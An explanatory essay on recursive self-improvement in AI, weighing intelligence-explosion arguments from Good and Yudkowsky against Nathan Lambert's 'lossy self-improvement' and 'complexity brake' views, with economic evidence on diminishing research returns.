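# Lossy self-improvement and the curse of complexity: diminishing returns when AI improves AI

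## What it means for AI to improve AI

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, and each version is better than the last at making further improvements. The idea dates from the 1960s, but it stayed speculative for decades because no AI system could do useful research. Language models now write much of the code at the companies that develop them and do a growing share of the research, so it has become a practical question whether RSI would make progress keep accelerating, continue at a steady pace, or slow down.

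Some informed people expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improving AI leads to runaway growth in capability. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to building AI, but he thinks friction will keep the gains from compounding into a fast takeoff. In March 2026 he named this "lossy self-improvement" (LSI). Others, many of them economists, think the outcome depends on a quantity that researchers can measure.

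### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good set out the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. As Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Good left implicit that the process must repeat, with the first machine designing a second, the second designing a third, and so on.

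The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea of recursive self-improvement in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He used the term narrowly, to mean an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms. Inventing a better way to store and retrieve memories looks like any other programming problem, except that the AI can install the new method in itself and continue working with an improved mind. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting interest. Someone who spends the $10 a bond pays each year receives $30 over three years, while someone who uses it to buy more bonds gets compound growth. But he did not think that self-improvement guarantees continued growth. A compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) can optimise itself once, run perhaps 50% faster, and then have no further improvements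 to make. Eurisko, an early AI program that modified its own rules of thumb, stalled after a few rounds. Yudkowsky claimed that a self-improving AI should "either flatline or blow up", because anything in between would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

The AI systems of 2026 do not improve themselves in this way. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes code, prepares data and runs experiments for a successor, much as a human colleague would, rather than rewriting its own network. The successor then has to go through a long and expensive training run. Conclusions about a program that edits itself in memory do not obviously apply to this slower loop.

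### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, begins as a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the network learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, and each error leads to a small adjustment of the weights. The average size of the errors is the pretraining loss, and models with lower loss are usually more capable. After pretraining, the model has learned a great deal but is still a poor assistant.

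Post-training is everything that comes afterwards. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, then ask people to choose between pairs of its answers and train it towards the ones they prefer. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI agents, traces this approach through InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to later systems that rely more on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This is easiest when a computer can check the result, as with a maths problem or a program that must pass a set of tests.

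Developers do not know in advance which network design, mixture of data or reward will work, and a final training run is too expensive to risk on an untested idea. So they try ideas on smaller models first. These experiments take up most of the computing. They used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used the rest, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

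Research of this kind needs people to decide what to try and to interpret puzzling results. It also needs experiment compute, which is used to test ideas rather than for the final training run, and data, which includes text for pretraining and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Increasingly, it needs inference compute to run trained models, including models that do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by its models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much the companies spend on this.

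An AI that can do research takes over some of the work of the people on this list, but it does not supply the chips for the experiments, and it needs chips of its own to run on.

### Four terms for measuring progress

A company can get a more capable model by paying for a bigger training run or by finding better methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures the improvement in methods. It doubles when the computing needed to reach a given level of capability halves. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the time needed to train a model to the same pretraining loss fell by a factor of 700 between then and 2026. That is about one doubling of efficiency every nine months. This estimate is based on one small, old model. A fuller measure would consider what models can do as well as their loss, and would account for methods that help only in very large training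 runs.

In economics, elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5. If that elasticity held over a larger range, doubling the number of researchers would raise the rate of discovery by about 41%. Elasticities multiply along a chain, which makes them useful for analysing feedback loops. If 1% more efficiency gave 2% more capability, and 1% more capability gave 0.3% more discoveries, then 1% more efficiency would give 0.6% more discoveries.

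Capability is harder to measure because it has no natural unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The slope that Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data implies that ten times as much training compute goes with about 15 more points.

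The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, uses a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and generally does better on shorter ones. In mid-2026 Anthropic estimated that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete was doubling about every four months, according to the blog post *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). At that pace, a two-hour horizon would become sixteen hours in a year. Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI for their own estimates but warn that both measures have flaws.

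### Helping, automating and accelerating

People use "recursive self-improvement" for quite different situations, and arguments about it go wrong when they slide from one to another.

In the loosest sense, AI improves AI by helping with AI research. Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that this has gone on for years, with developers using one generation of models to write code for the next. In June 2026, Fortune reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. By September, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, which the company defines as completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. OpenAI had by then announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined work.

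Full automation is a much stronger condition. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term RSI for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The company wrote that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable once AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. Research could be automatable in this sense without being automated, because a company might still employ the humans due to regulation or slowness to change.

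Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up, whoever does the work, without growth in the number of human researchers or the amount of computing hardware. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and the staff of leading AI companies two- to threefold. Such growth could speed up progress for a while without any help from AI, so faster progress alone does not establish that a feedback loop is driving it.

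A more capable AI is not necessarily a better AI researcher. Liu and colleagues point out that a system can keep producing better agents while the procedure that improves them stays fixed. In that case, the agents' progress at their tasks does not speed up further improvement.

### Why "unquestionably" does not follow

Full automation does not guarantee an explosion, although Good inferred one directly from it. Suppose a machine surpasses every human at everything, including machine design, and builds a better machine, which builds a better one in turn, with no human taking part. If the second machine is 50% more capable than the first, the third is 25% more capable than the second, and the percentage gain keeps halving, every machine is better than the one that designed it, but none ever reaches 2.4 times the capability of the first.

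Good's argument lacks a premise about the size of the gains. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied one, the "proportionality thesis", which Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. It says that an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If that holds, the 50% gains continue and the machines leave everyone behind, but the thesis is an empirical claim and could be false. Cunningham and colleagues, who single out Good's sentence, name two ways the explosion could fail after full automation. Ideas may get harder to find, as in the halving example, or the loop may run short of something that AI capability does not provide, such as computing power for experiments.

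People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that research effort would grow too, since more efficient AI means more AI researchers on the same chips. Whether an explosion happens then depends on whether effort grows faster than the problems get harder. This is a better argument than Good's, but it doesn't support his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

### The shapes that growth can take

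Doubling times are the easiest way to tell the possible outcomes apart. If capability takes one year to double, then two years, then four, growth is slowing, but it need not stop or have a ceiling. Someone who predicts slowing growth may still expect AI to become vastly more capable.

If every doubling takes a year, capability grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate, and increases about a thousandfold in ten years. With fixed inputs, this happens only if the strength of the feedback exactly balances the rising difficulty of research, which economists call a knife-edge case. Yudkowsky doubts there is a middle course between stagnation and explosive growth for much the same reason. Industries that grew steadily in the past generally did so by continually increasing their research effort.

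In accelerating growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and how fast the intervals shrink matters. If they keep halving, from 12 months to 6, then 3, then one and a half, infinitely many doublings fit into two years and the curve approaches a vertical line. If they instead shrink to a half, a third and a quarter of the first interval, and so on (12 months, then 6, 4 and 3), their total has no limit and the curve never becomes vertical, although it still grows faster than any exponential.

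The intervals in that series are the first one divided by two, three, four and so on. Ord argues that recent economic models of RSI have conflated these two kinds of acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the vertical case, in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. Most writers use it more loosely, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The curve may describe growth for a while, perhaps across a very large range of capability, until growth meets some limit.

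The time each cycle of self-improvement takes matters as much as the gain it produces. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first human-made critical nuclear reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, where each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The neutron count doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Enrico Fermi to shut the pile down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had sustained the same factor on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

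For AI, the equivalent delay is the time one generation takes to produce the next, including the experiments and the training run. Ord shows that if this time has a fixed minimum, growth can never become vertical, however large the gain from each generation. Growth could still be faster than exponential until the time between generations reaches that minimum.

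## The argument for lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert has spent several years post-training open language models, and he now heads Trillium Labs, a non-profit that does the same kind of work. His doubts about an intelligence explosion come largely from that experience. He set them out in *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay published on 22 March 2026 in his newsletter, Interconnects.

The argument began as a reply to AI 2027, a forecast in which AI agents speed up AI research, first to twice its normal pace and eventually to a hundred times. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), Lambert called this "very unlikely". AI research has no test of success as simple as the rules of Go, which settle who has won and were all that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, had to train on. He also thought that benchmark scores made progress look faster than it was.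 Companies target new benchmarks and commonly pay for training data that looks almost identical to the questions. A score can then rise sharply within 18 months without the model improving as fast at anything else. Lambert concluded that AI was spreading into new areas and continuing to improve in old ones, but not accelerating.

### What a runaway loop would need

The March essay gives three conditions for RSI. The loop has to be closed, so that models can keep improving themselves and producing further models. It has to amplify itself, with each new model bringing a bigger improvement than the last. And it has to keep running without losing efficiency, because added friction would turn the exponential into a sigmoid, which climbs steeply and then levels off. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three conditions.

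The efficiency condition is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose that without friction each generation of models would be 50% better than the last, and that friction always wastes 30% of the gain. Each generation is then 35% better, and after ten generations capability has grown about 20-fold instead of 58-fold, but the growth still compounds. The growth rate falls over time only if friction wastes a larger share of the gain as models improve.

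Lambert writes that the more compute and agents a company applies to a problem, the more loss and repetition it will see. He also argues that leading models are becoming more complex to build, and that this acts as a "complexity brake", a term he takes from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen.

His best evidence of growing complexity comes from his own field. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a talk at Cornell in November, Lambert said that the typical post-training recipe had changed more in the past year than in the previous three. InstructGPT needed three stages in 2022, while by 2026 some developers were training a separate specialist model for each domain and merging them into one. The practice tasks have also become longer. At Microsoft AI, a model's median attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. These changes make the next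 model harder to build, but they don't show that the gains are shrinking. Models improved a great deal over the same years, and developers presumably accepted the complicated recipes because they worked.

By "lossy", Lambert means that there is friction in self-improvement, so companies put in more and more effort and get less progress out of it than RSI would require. The word has caused some confusion. In computing, lossy compression saves space by discarding information, as JPEG does. One reader of the essay had expected it to claim that self-improvement makes a model better at one objective and worse at others, and complained that most of the argument was about bottlenecks. Lambert replied in the Interconnects comments that he had spent a while looking for a better term, and that the idea needed one to catch on. Whether models lose information when they train on the output of earlier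 models is a separate question.

### Automatable research is too narrow

Lambert agrees that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, as they do in autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. But a model with lower loss is not necessarily more useful to people. Scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing, predict that the loss will keep falling, but not how much economic value will follow. Reinforcement learning is closer to what developers want, since a training task can usually also serve as a test. Even so, a model that improves at the tasks may not improve at designing experiments or building its successor.

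Lambert thinks the best researchers make many ideas work together while tracking many measures. He estimates that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. If he is right, an agent that quickly brings a model to within 3% of the best result has met less than a tenth of the challenge. The figure is a practitioner's impression, though, and nobody has measured it.

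Lambert has also watched a similar promise fail. During his PhD, from 2017 to 2022, people were very excited about AutoML, a field that used statistical search to choose a network's design and settings automatically, but it never changed his job. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because AutoML generally searched among options that people had laid out in advance, whereas a coding agent can write a method that nobody listed. Lambert expects language models to achieve more than AutoML did, but in March he didn't expect that to be enough to take top researchers' jobs any time soon.

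He also compares research to writing, where models improved up to a point and then mostly stalled because readers' preferences conflict. Research has a much higher ceiling, but he expects models to stall there too, because there are too many directions to search and no clear target.

Some readers thought maths offered a way around this. One argued that models could generate a near-infinite supply of mathematical training data, and predicted that an AI would be the best mathematician in 2027, with coding and then probably physics to follow. Lambert replied that models were "quite awful" at creating data and were better at getting the most out of existing data. The prediction about maths now looks good, given OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. Lambert counts that solution among the year's breakthroughs in a later Interconnects essay, but he regards maths as an exception. In *Where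 I stand on RSI* (2026), he wrote that current techniques solve problems people know how to state, and do not generalise nearly as well to harder problems whose answers a computer can only partly check.

Another reader asked whether people could eventually translate much of AI research into tasks that are easy to check. How long this friction lasts depends largely on the answer. It would shrink gradually if researchers, or the models themselves, learned to turn vague goals into good tests. Lambert thinks creating those tests is the difficult part. In an October essay on benchmarks in *Interconnects*, he wrote that it is hard to know which score to raise, even though raising a score is easy.

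### More agents, smaller gains

Lambert thinks that even if a company has the equivalent of 10,000 remote workers in a data centre, it will be nearly impossible to direct them all at one problem. He gives the example of a single researcher, for whom moving from handwritten code to autocomplete, and then to autonomous agents, brought massive gains. Running three or four agents on different parts of a problem brings another large gain. A few people can get more out of 30 or 40 agents, but hardly anyone could come up with 300 to 400 tasks for agents every day. Lambert expects AI models to have the same trouble soon when they do the planning.

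In this example, both the people and the agents limit progress. People run out of time and of ideas for tasks. Agents that run on similar models tend to produce similar solutions, so the thousandth agent may only repeat what the first hundred tried. An AI planner could ease the limit on people, but it wouldn't make the agents more varied. Experiments also take time, no matter how many agents are available. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the steps that can't run in parallel limit how much faster the whole task can get.

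One of Lambert's readers asked whether this friction was fixed or "just today's bottleneck". The shortage of human attention already looks more like a temporary bottleneck. By September, Lambert was describing companies in which thousands of agents worked fairly productively at the same time. A podcast with the AI researcher Noam Brown had made him realize how large the short-term acceleration from this could be. But he warned against mistaking it for RSI. A company that runs many more agents is using more inference compute, and the benefits of that should be fairly predictable.

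It is less clear whether repetition sets a lasting limit. In March, Lambert wrote that the gains from adding agents would strictly saturate. Yet in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026), he listed scaling laws for multi-agent systems among the questions researchers had barely explored. Without such laws, nobody can say whether the gains run out at a hundred agents or a million, so the March claim is a conjecture.

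### People decide who gets the chips

AI companies raise enormous sums, turn computing power into revenue and repeat the process, while spending heavily on research. Lambert thinks research leaders will keep deciding which projects get the chips, however good the models become. The early improvements from AI were local and used less than $1 million of resources a day. He thinks a company is unlikely to set aside billions of dollars' worth of computing for AI models to run experiments from end to end on their own.

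He says this has only a minor effect on the pace of progress. He offers it mainly to reassure people who fear losing control of AI, because humans would still control the budget. It is also the easiest friction for a company to remove. If agents used the chips better than people did, a company that kept the chips from them would risk falling behind its competitors.

Lambert has since added a financial constraint. In September he doubted that the leading companies could afford to keep devoting a constant share of their growing compute to internal research, especially as they plan to go public, which would bring more scrutiny of their costs.

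Lambert gave organisations still more weight in *RSI's human factors* (7 December 2026). Many observers wrongly thought Google was finished as a developer of leading models after Jeff Dean, Noam Shazeer and other senior researchers left, and Lambert had considered that view himself. Meta had plenty of resources but succeeded with its newer Muse models only after breaking up its Llama team, which was notorious for infighting. He infers that a company's structure can matter more than its best individuals or early access to its own best model. He also suggests that fitting autonomous agents into a company at scale may prove harder than organising people. That could be true, but the examples do not show it. Agents do not resign or fight over status, so whatever makes them hard to organise will probably be something else.

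### A third stage with no clear path

Lambert expects AI to take over the work in stages, beginning with engineering. Agents will handle complicated infrastructure and keep the chips busier, so a company can run more experiments. Next, AI will automate basic model research, starting with low-level code for the chips and moving on to small experiments and choices about network design. Lambert considers both stages real.

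He sees no simple way to scale up beyond them. Companies would have to get thousands of agents to work together, or models would have to make more original discoveries, such as the successor to reasoning models, which improved by using more computing on each answer. He worries that AI will greatly speed up the search for higher scores without bringing the paradigm shifts needed for new kinds of AI. One of his examples is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from experience after its initial training.

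Lambert rules out a fast takeoff in the next few years, but still expects at least a year of rapid progress at the frontier and, within a few years, momentous changes that destabilise society. He thinks AI could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the everyday sense of a drop-in replacement for most remote workers. When a reader asked for his timeline, he said that by his own definition AGI had arguably already arrived.

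Lambert writes that so many people expect one because the bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential. Larger models brought a leap with GPT-4 in 2023, reasoning models had brought another by 2025, and AI-assisted development is now bringing a third. But this history could also support the opposite conclusion, because overall growth can stay exponential for a long time if a new sigmoid starts each time the last one flattens. Lambert's forecast therefore depends on AI doing little to hasten the next paradigm. He presents this as a worry and gives no direct evidence for it.

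### How the view changed during 2026

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over AI safety, and the risks of RSI became national news in the United States. Lambert responded in Interconnects by describing RSI in more economic terms. Companies can use compute for a training run or for finding a better recipe for the model, and RSI is a way to spend more on the recipe. He agreed that this was bringing benefits but thought insiders overestimated the return, noting that efficiency gains had not yet added up to massively smaller and cheaper models.

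Later that month Lambert called RSI "a tool to sustain progress in the face of exponential costs". He said foundational breakthroughs that took imagination would change his mind. The companies might conceivably have made such breakthroughs and kept them secret, but he was very unsure whether they had. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, who leans towards somewhat faster scenarios than Lambert does, told him in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (2026) that the companies' published figures were not strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration. Denain was most struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex, the company's coding agent, was doubling every month. He took this as some evidence that they found it valuable, though part of the rise could reflect a switch from other tools.

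Another podcast unsettled Lambert more. He agreed with most of what John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill said about the limits of current techniques, but their timelines surprised him. Schulman expected AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive in about two years, which Millidge found plausible, while O'Neill said five to ten. Schulman also expected AI to surpass top human experts at all computer-based work in three to four years. Lambert accepts that designing and running experiments could soon become ten times faster, but he does not expect the same for forming hypotheses and building intuition. He thinks human understanding will be the main bottleneck.

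He went further in October, in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He wrote that AI would be superhuman at engineering large systems of chips within a few years, and that it seemed reasonable to predict that AI would automate pretraining research in two to three years, at least for network design and data selection in the current class of models. He had already expected AI to take over basic model research, but had not given a date.

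The concession applies to a shrinking share of the work, at least as measured by compute. At Cornell, Lambert showed estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis in which pretraining fell from 67% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026. Post-training rose from 5% to 55% over the same period, and he thinks good judgement is hardest to automate there.

Lambert's December essay contains the clearest revision. He wrote that if companies fail to integrate their agents well, their spending on AI will rise rapidly while model quality shows only linear or diminishing returns. He had predicted something close to this in March but no longer expects it. His only reason is that AI will help make models dramatically cheaper, because progress in pretraining and in the cost of running models is much easier to check than most AI research. Cheaper models let a company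 run more agents on the same chips, which is the feedback that believers in an intelligence explosion rely on.

Lambert still rejects their conclusion. He and his co-host Florian Brand discussed the limits of RSI and the prospects for 2027 in *Podcast #21* (2026) on 2 December. Five days later, he said AI researchers were very unlikely to be idle in 12 months, after the intelligence explosion that some forecasters expect in 2027.

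### What "more linear than exponential" means

In March, Lambert predicted that progress would look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. He did not say how he was measuring progress, and the forecast could be bold or almost trivial depending on the measure.

Linear growth in time horizon would be a sharp break with the recent trend. At the pace Anthropic estimated, a horizon that grew from two hours to 16 in one year would reach 128 hours the next. With linear growth, it would gain another 14 hours and reach only 30.

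The Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, behaves like a logarithm, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. A model family that gains a steady 15 points a year is improving as if its training compute grew tenfold every year. One reader may therefore describe the trend as linear and another as exponential, even though they are looking at the same data.

In October, Lambert predicted that the effective cost of model intelligence would fall near-exponentially over the coming years, possibly faster than it had been falling. He was therefore not referring to cost when he used the word "linear".

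Judging by his later essays, he most likely means that capability scores will rise in a roughly straight line while the resources behind them grow exponentially, and that companies will need AI's help just to keep the line straight. This position is reasonable, but it is much less sceptical than the word "linear" suggests, because it allows for AI to become enormously more capable within a decade. It still differs from an intelligence explosion, in which the scores would curve upwards.

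Lambert is wary of the benchmark indices that this reading needs. In his October essay on benchmarks, he calls them useful but "massively flawed" and says the field should soon phase out single scores for intelligence because models now do so many different things. If people use the scores anyway, the latest evidence is a problem for his argument. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The one-off gains that Lambert expects from automating engineering could explain a single change in the rate of improvement, but not a rate that keeps rising.

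## The argument that complexity slows progress

Lambert borrowed the term "complexity brake" from *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay about the human brain that Paul Allen and Mark Greaves published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They were responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that a singularity, the point at which ever-smarter machines surpass all human abilities, would arrive by 2045. Kurzweil based his prediction on exponential trends in technology, including computer hardware.

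Allen and Greaves replied that the singularity would require much smarter software as well as faster computers. They thought writing that software required a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, and they argued that such understanding does not accelerate. The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the complexity brake, and because of it they expected the singularity to be "a very long time coming".

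AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), a step-by-step reconstruction of Allen and Greaves's essay, lists two shortcuts they considered: duplicating a brain and creating something equivalent from scratch. They doubted that anyone could duplicate a brain soon, because even a good scan would not show how the parts behave. They thought the complexity brake also applied to AI research, so starting from scratch would be no quicker. AI Impacts objected that these claims were only qualitative, and that slow progress and a long way to go do not rule out a singularity by 2045 unless someone measures both the speed and the distance.

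### Progress without understanding

Developers did start from scratch, and they built capable systems without the theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary. Training sets a network's weights, and nobody has to know what any particular weight does. Cannon (2011) raised a similar objection in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, within days of Allen and Greaves's essay. He expected people to scan brains and run the scans as models, which is not how AI developed, but he was right that people could build a capable system without understanding it.

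The complexity brake has to be restated to apply to today's AI. The restated claim is that each improvement makes building a model more complicated, so the next improvement takes more thought or more experiments. Developers still have to understand their own methods, such as how to mix the data, which rewards to use and how to keep a huge number of chips working together. Where they have no theory, they run experiments.

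Allen and Greaves used the brake to argue that machines would not match people any time soon. The newer version makes a weaker claim, which is only about how fast AI improves. "Curse of complexity" is a looser name for the same idea. Allen and Greaves did not use it, and Lambert kept their word, "brake", which is more accurate because a brake can slow a car without stopping it.

### Why one advance might make the next harder

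Three separate mechanisms could produce this effect, and AI would change each of them differently.

People tend to find the easiest ideas first, which leaves harder ones for later. Economists call this "fishing out". For example, if a training run spends half its compute on duplicated text, removing the duplicates doubles its efficiency, but that gain is available only once. AI systems doing research would face the same shortage of easy ideas as human researchers, although they might notice some that people had missed. Occasionally a discovery opens up a new supply of easy ideas, as reasoning models did.

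Researchers also have to learn more before they can contribute. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2008) studied this using 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technological categories examined. Inventors became more specialised, and their age at first invention increased by about 0.66 years per decade. The age figures are less reliable because Jones took birth dates from a public website that covered only some inventors.

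He gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who knew how.

The burden of knowledge exists because people cannot directly transfer what they know. As Jones points out, everyone is born knowing little and learns at a limited rate. A developer can train a model once and run thousands of copies that share all its knowledge, so the burden is likely to be much lighter for AI. A model still has to be told what the developer has discovered since its training. It often gets this information by reading documents at the start of a task, and the developer pays for that reading every time.

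The remaining mechanism is that systems with many interacting parts are hard to change without breaking something. A training process with n components, such as data filters and rewards, has n(n−1)/2 pairs that might interact. Ten components make 45 pairs, while 100 make 4,950, or 110 times as many. If each new pair has an independent 1% chance of causing a problem, adding an eleventh component causes no problems about 90% of the time, but adding a 101st causes none only about 37% of the time.

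The software engineer Steve Newman applied this idea to AI in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a blog post from the GPT-4 era. He wrote that as training becomes more complex, it gets harder to find improvements that do not interfere with existing ones, and developers have to re-tune more after each change. Lambert describes the same difficulty in post-training.

But the formula counts possible interactions, and engineers design systems to prevent most of them. Suppose they divide the 100 components into ten groups of ten, and let the groups affect one another only through fixed interfaces. That leaves 45 pairs inside each group and 45 pairs of groups, or 495 in total, a tenth of the original number. Well-organised software is divided this way, but a neural network is harder to divide because training on any task adjusts the same weights, so more training on maths can change how the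 model writes. Developers who train a separate specialist for each domain avoid some of this interference, but it may return when they merge the specialists.

### Patents, chips and research budgets

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, and that each addition brings a smaller return. In *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation* (2010), Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter looked for the same pattern in invention, using US patent data to examine whether innovation was likely to remain as productive as it had been. They concluded that the usual optimism might be unwarranted. Jones cites older studies that found patents per research worker or dollar falling in many countries and in US manufacturing.

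However, patents are a poor unit of discovery. One may cover a new kind of transistor and another a slightly better hinge, and companies' reasons for patenting change over time. Larger teams also reduce the number of patents per inventor, even if each inventor is named on as many patents as before. The growth in team size that Jones found would by itself cut patents per inventor by 26%.

The result also depends on which companies are studied. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) matched patents to census records of all US private businesses with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending fell among publicly traded companies, much as the older studies had found, but rose among all companies, as did measures that give more weight to important patents. For an individual company, a 10% larger research budget went with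 about 2.5% more patents at the start of the period and 4.7% more near the end.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) measured results instead of patents in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of something useful, such as crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip, divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They found it falling sharply almost everywhere they looked. Chip density kept doubling at a steady pace, but this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips had fallen by the same factor.

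A simple equation describes this pattern:

growth rate = δ × H × A^(−β)

Here H is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and δ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as A rises. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is 0.5, the same researchers produce a tenth of the original growth rate once A is 100 times higher.

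Research productivity in this sense can fall without researchers achieving less in absolute terms, because going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts the same as going from a billion to two billion. Chips kept improving exponentially for decades despite the fall because the industry kept adding researchers. People disagree about whether AI systems could supply that growing effort themselves in AI research, which depends on the returns to that research.

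Fort and colleagues think Bloom's team misread the figures for the whole economy. Bloom's team assumed that new ideas turn into economic growth at a constant rate, so slow growth had to mean fewer ideas per researcher. In the census data, growth in a company's patents was at least as strongly associated with growth in its productivity in later years as in earlier ones, while other factors held growth back. Their criticism is weaker for chips, where transistor density measures the technology itself. They also accept that companies may be gaining less from one another's ideas, which would be another kind of diminishing return.

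The evidence for diminishing returns is therefore good in chips and disputed for the economy as a whole. It is much weaker evidence that complexity is the cause. Jones shows that the burden of knowledge affects growth in much the same way as fishing out, the depletion of easy ideas, so totals like these can't be used to distinguish the two. The difference matters for AI because copying a model avoids much of the burden of knowledge but does not replenish easy ideas.

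### A simulated limit

Susnjak, Mcintosh and colleagues (2026), in *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, suggest that complexity may do more than slow progress. They propose that AI systems may have a critical point, comparable to the temperature at which water freezes, beyond which extra complexity brings plateaus or instability instead of greater capability. They explored this with an agent-based model, a simulation in which many separate units follow programmed rules. The simulated systems went from predictable improvement to erratic behaviour, and the researchers compared statistical methods for detecting the change.

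A simulation like this can show that the idea is coherent and that a particular method would detect the warning signs, but not that real AI systems have a critical point, because the simulated systems follow rules the researchers set. Benchmark scores are also an awkward proxy for complexity, because they measure capability and the hypothesis is that complexity and capability diverge.

Susnjak and colleagues connect their results to the uneven abilities of language models, which can solve some very hard problems but fail at easier ones. But models have been uneven throughout years of rapid improvement, so unevenness alone is not a sign that a limit is near.

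### Replies from Kurzweil and Gwern

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves cited only his 2001 essay and did not address the arguments in his 2005 book. He also argued that they overestimated the brain's complexity. He reasoned that the genome contains the brain's design but is far too small to describe every circuit separately, so the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns.

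Language models support part of Kurzweil's reply. The code that defines and trains a network is tiny compared with the billions of weights that training produces, so a simple design can yield a very complicated result. But a short design may still be hard to find, and Lambert worries that the training recipe itself keeps getting longer. Kurzweil's reply therefore works better against the argument about brains than against the newer one about AI development.

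Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* responds to a different argument, which the writer Ramez Naam made against a rapid takeoff. Naam drew on computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the computing needed for a problem grows as the problem gets larger. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as itself.

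Branwen points out that this cannot be literally right, since the AI could copy itself and get a mind 100% as intelligent. A more sensible version is that a fixed amount of computing yields smaller and smaller gains. Branwen accepts that this may be true but sees no reason for the amount of computing to stay fixed.

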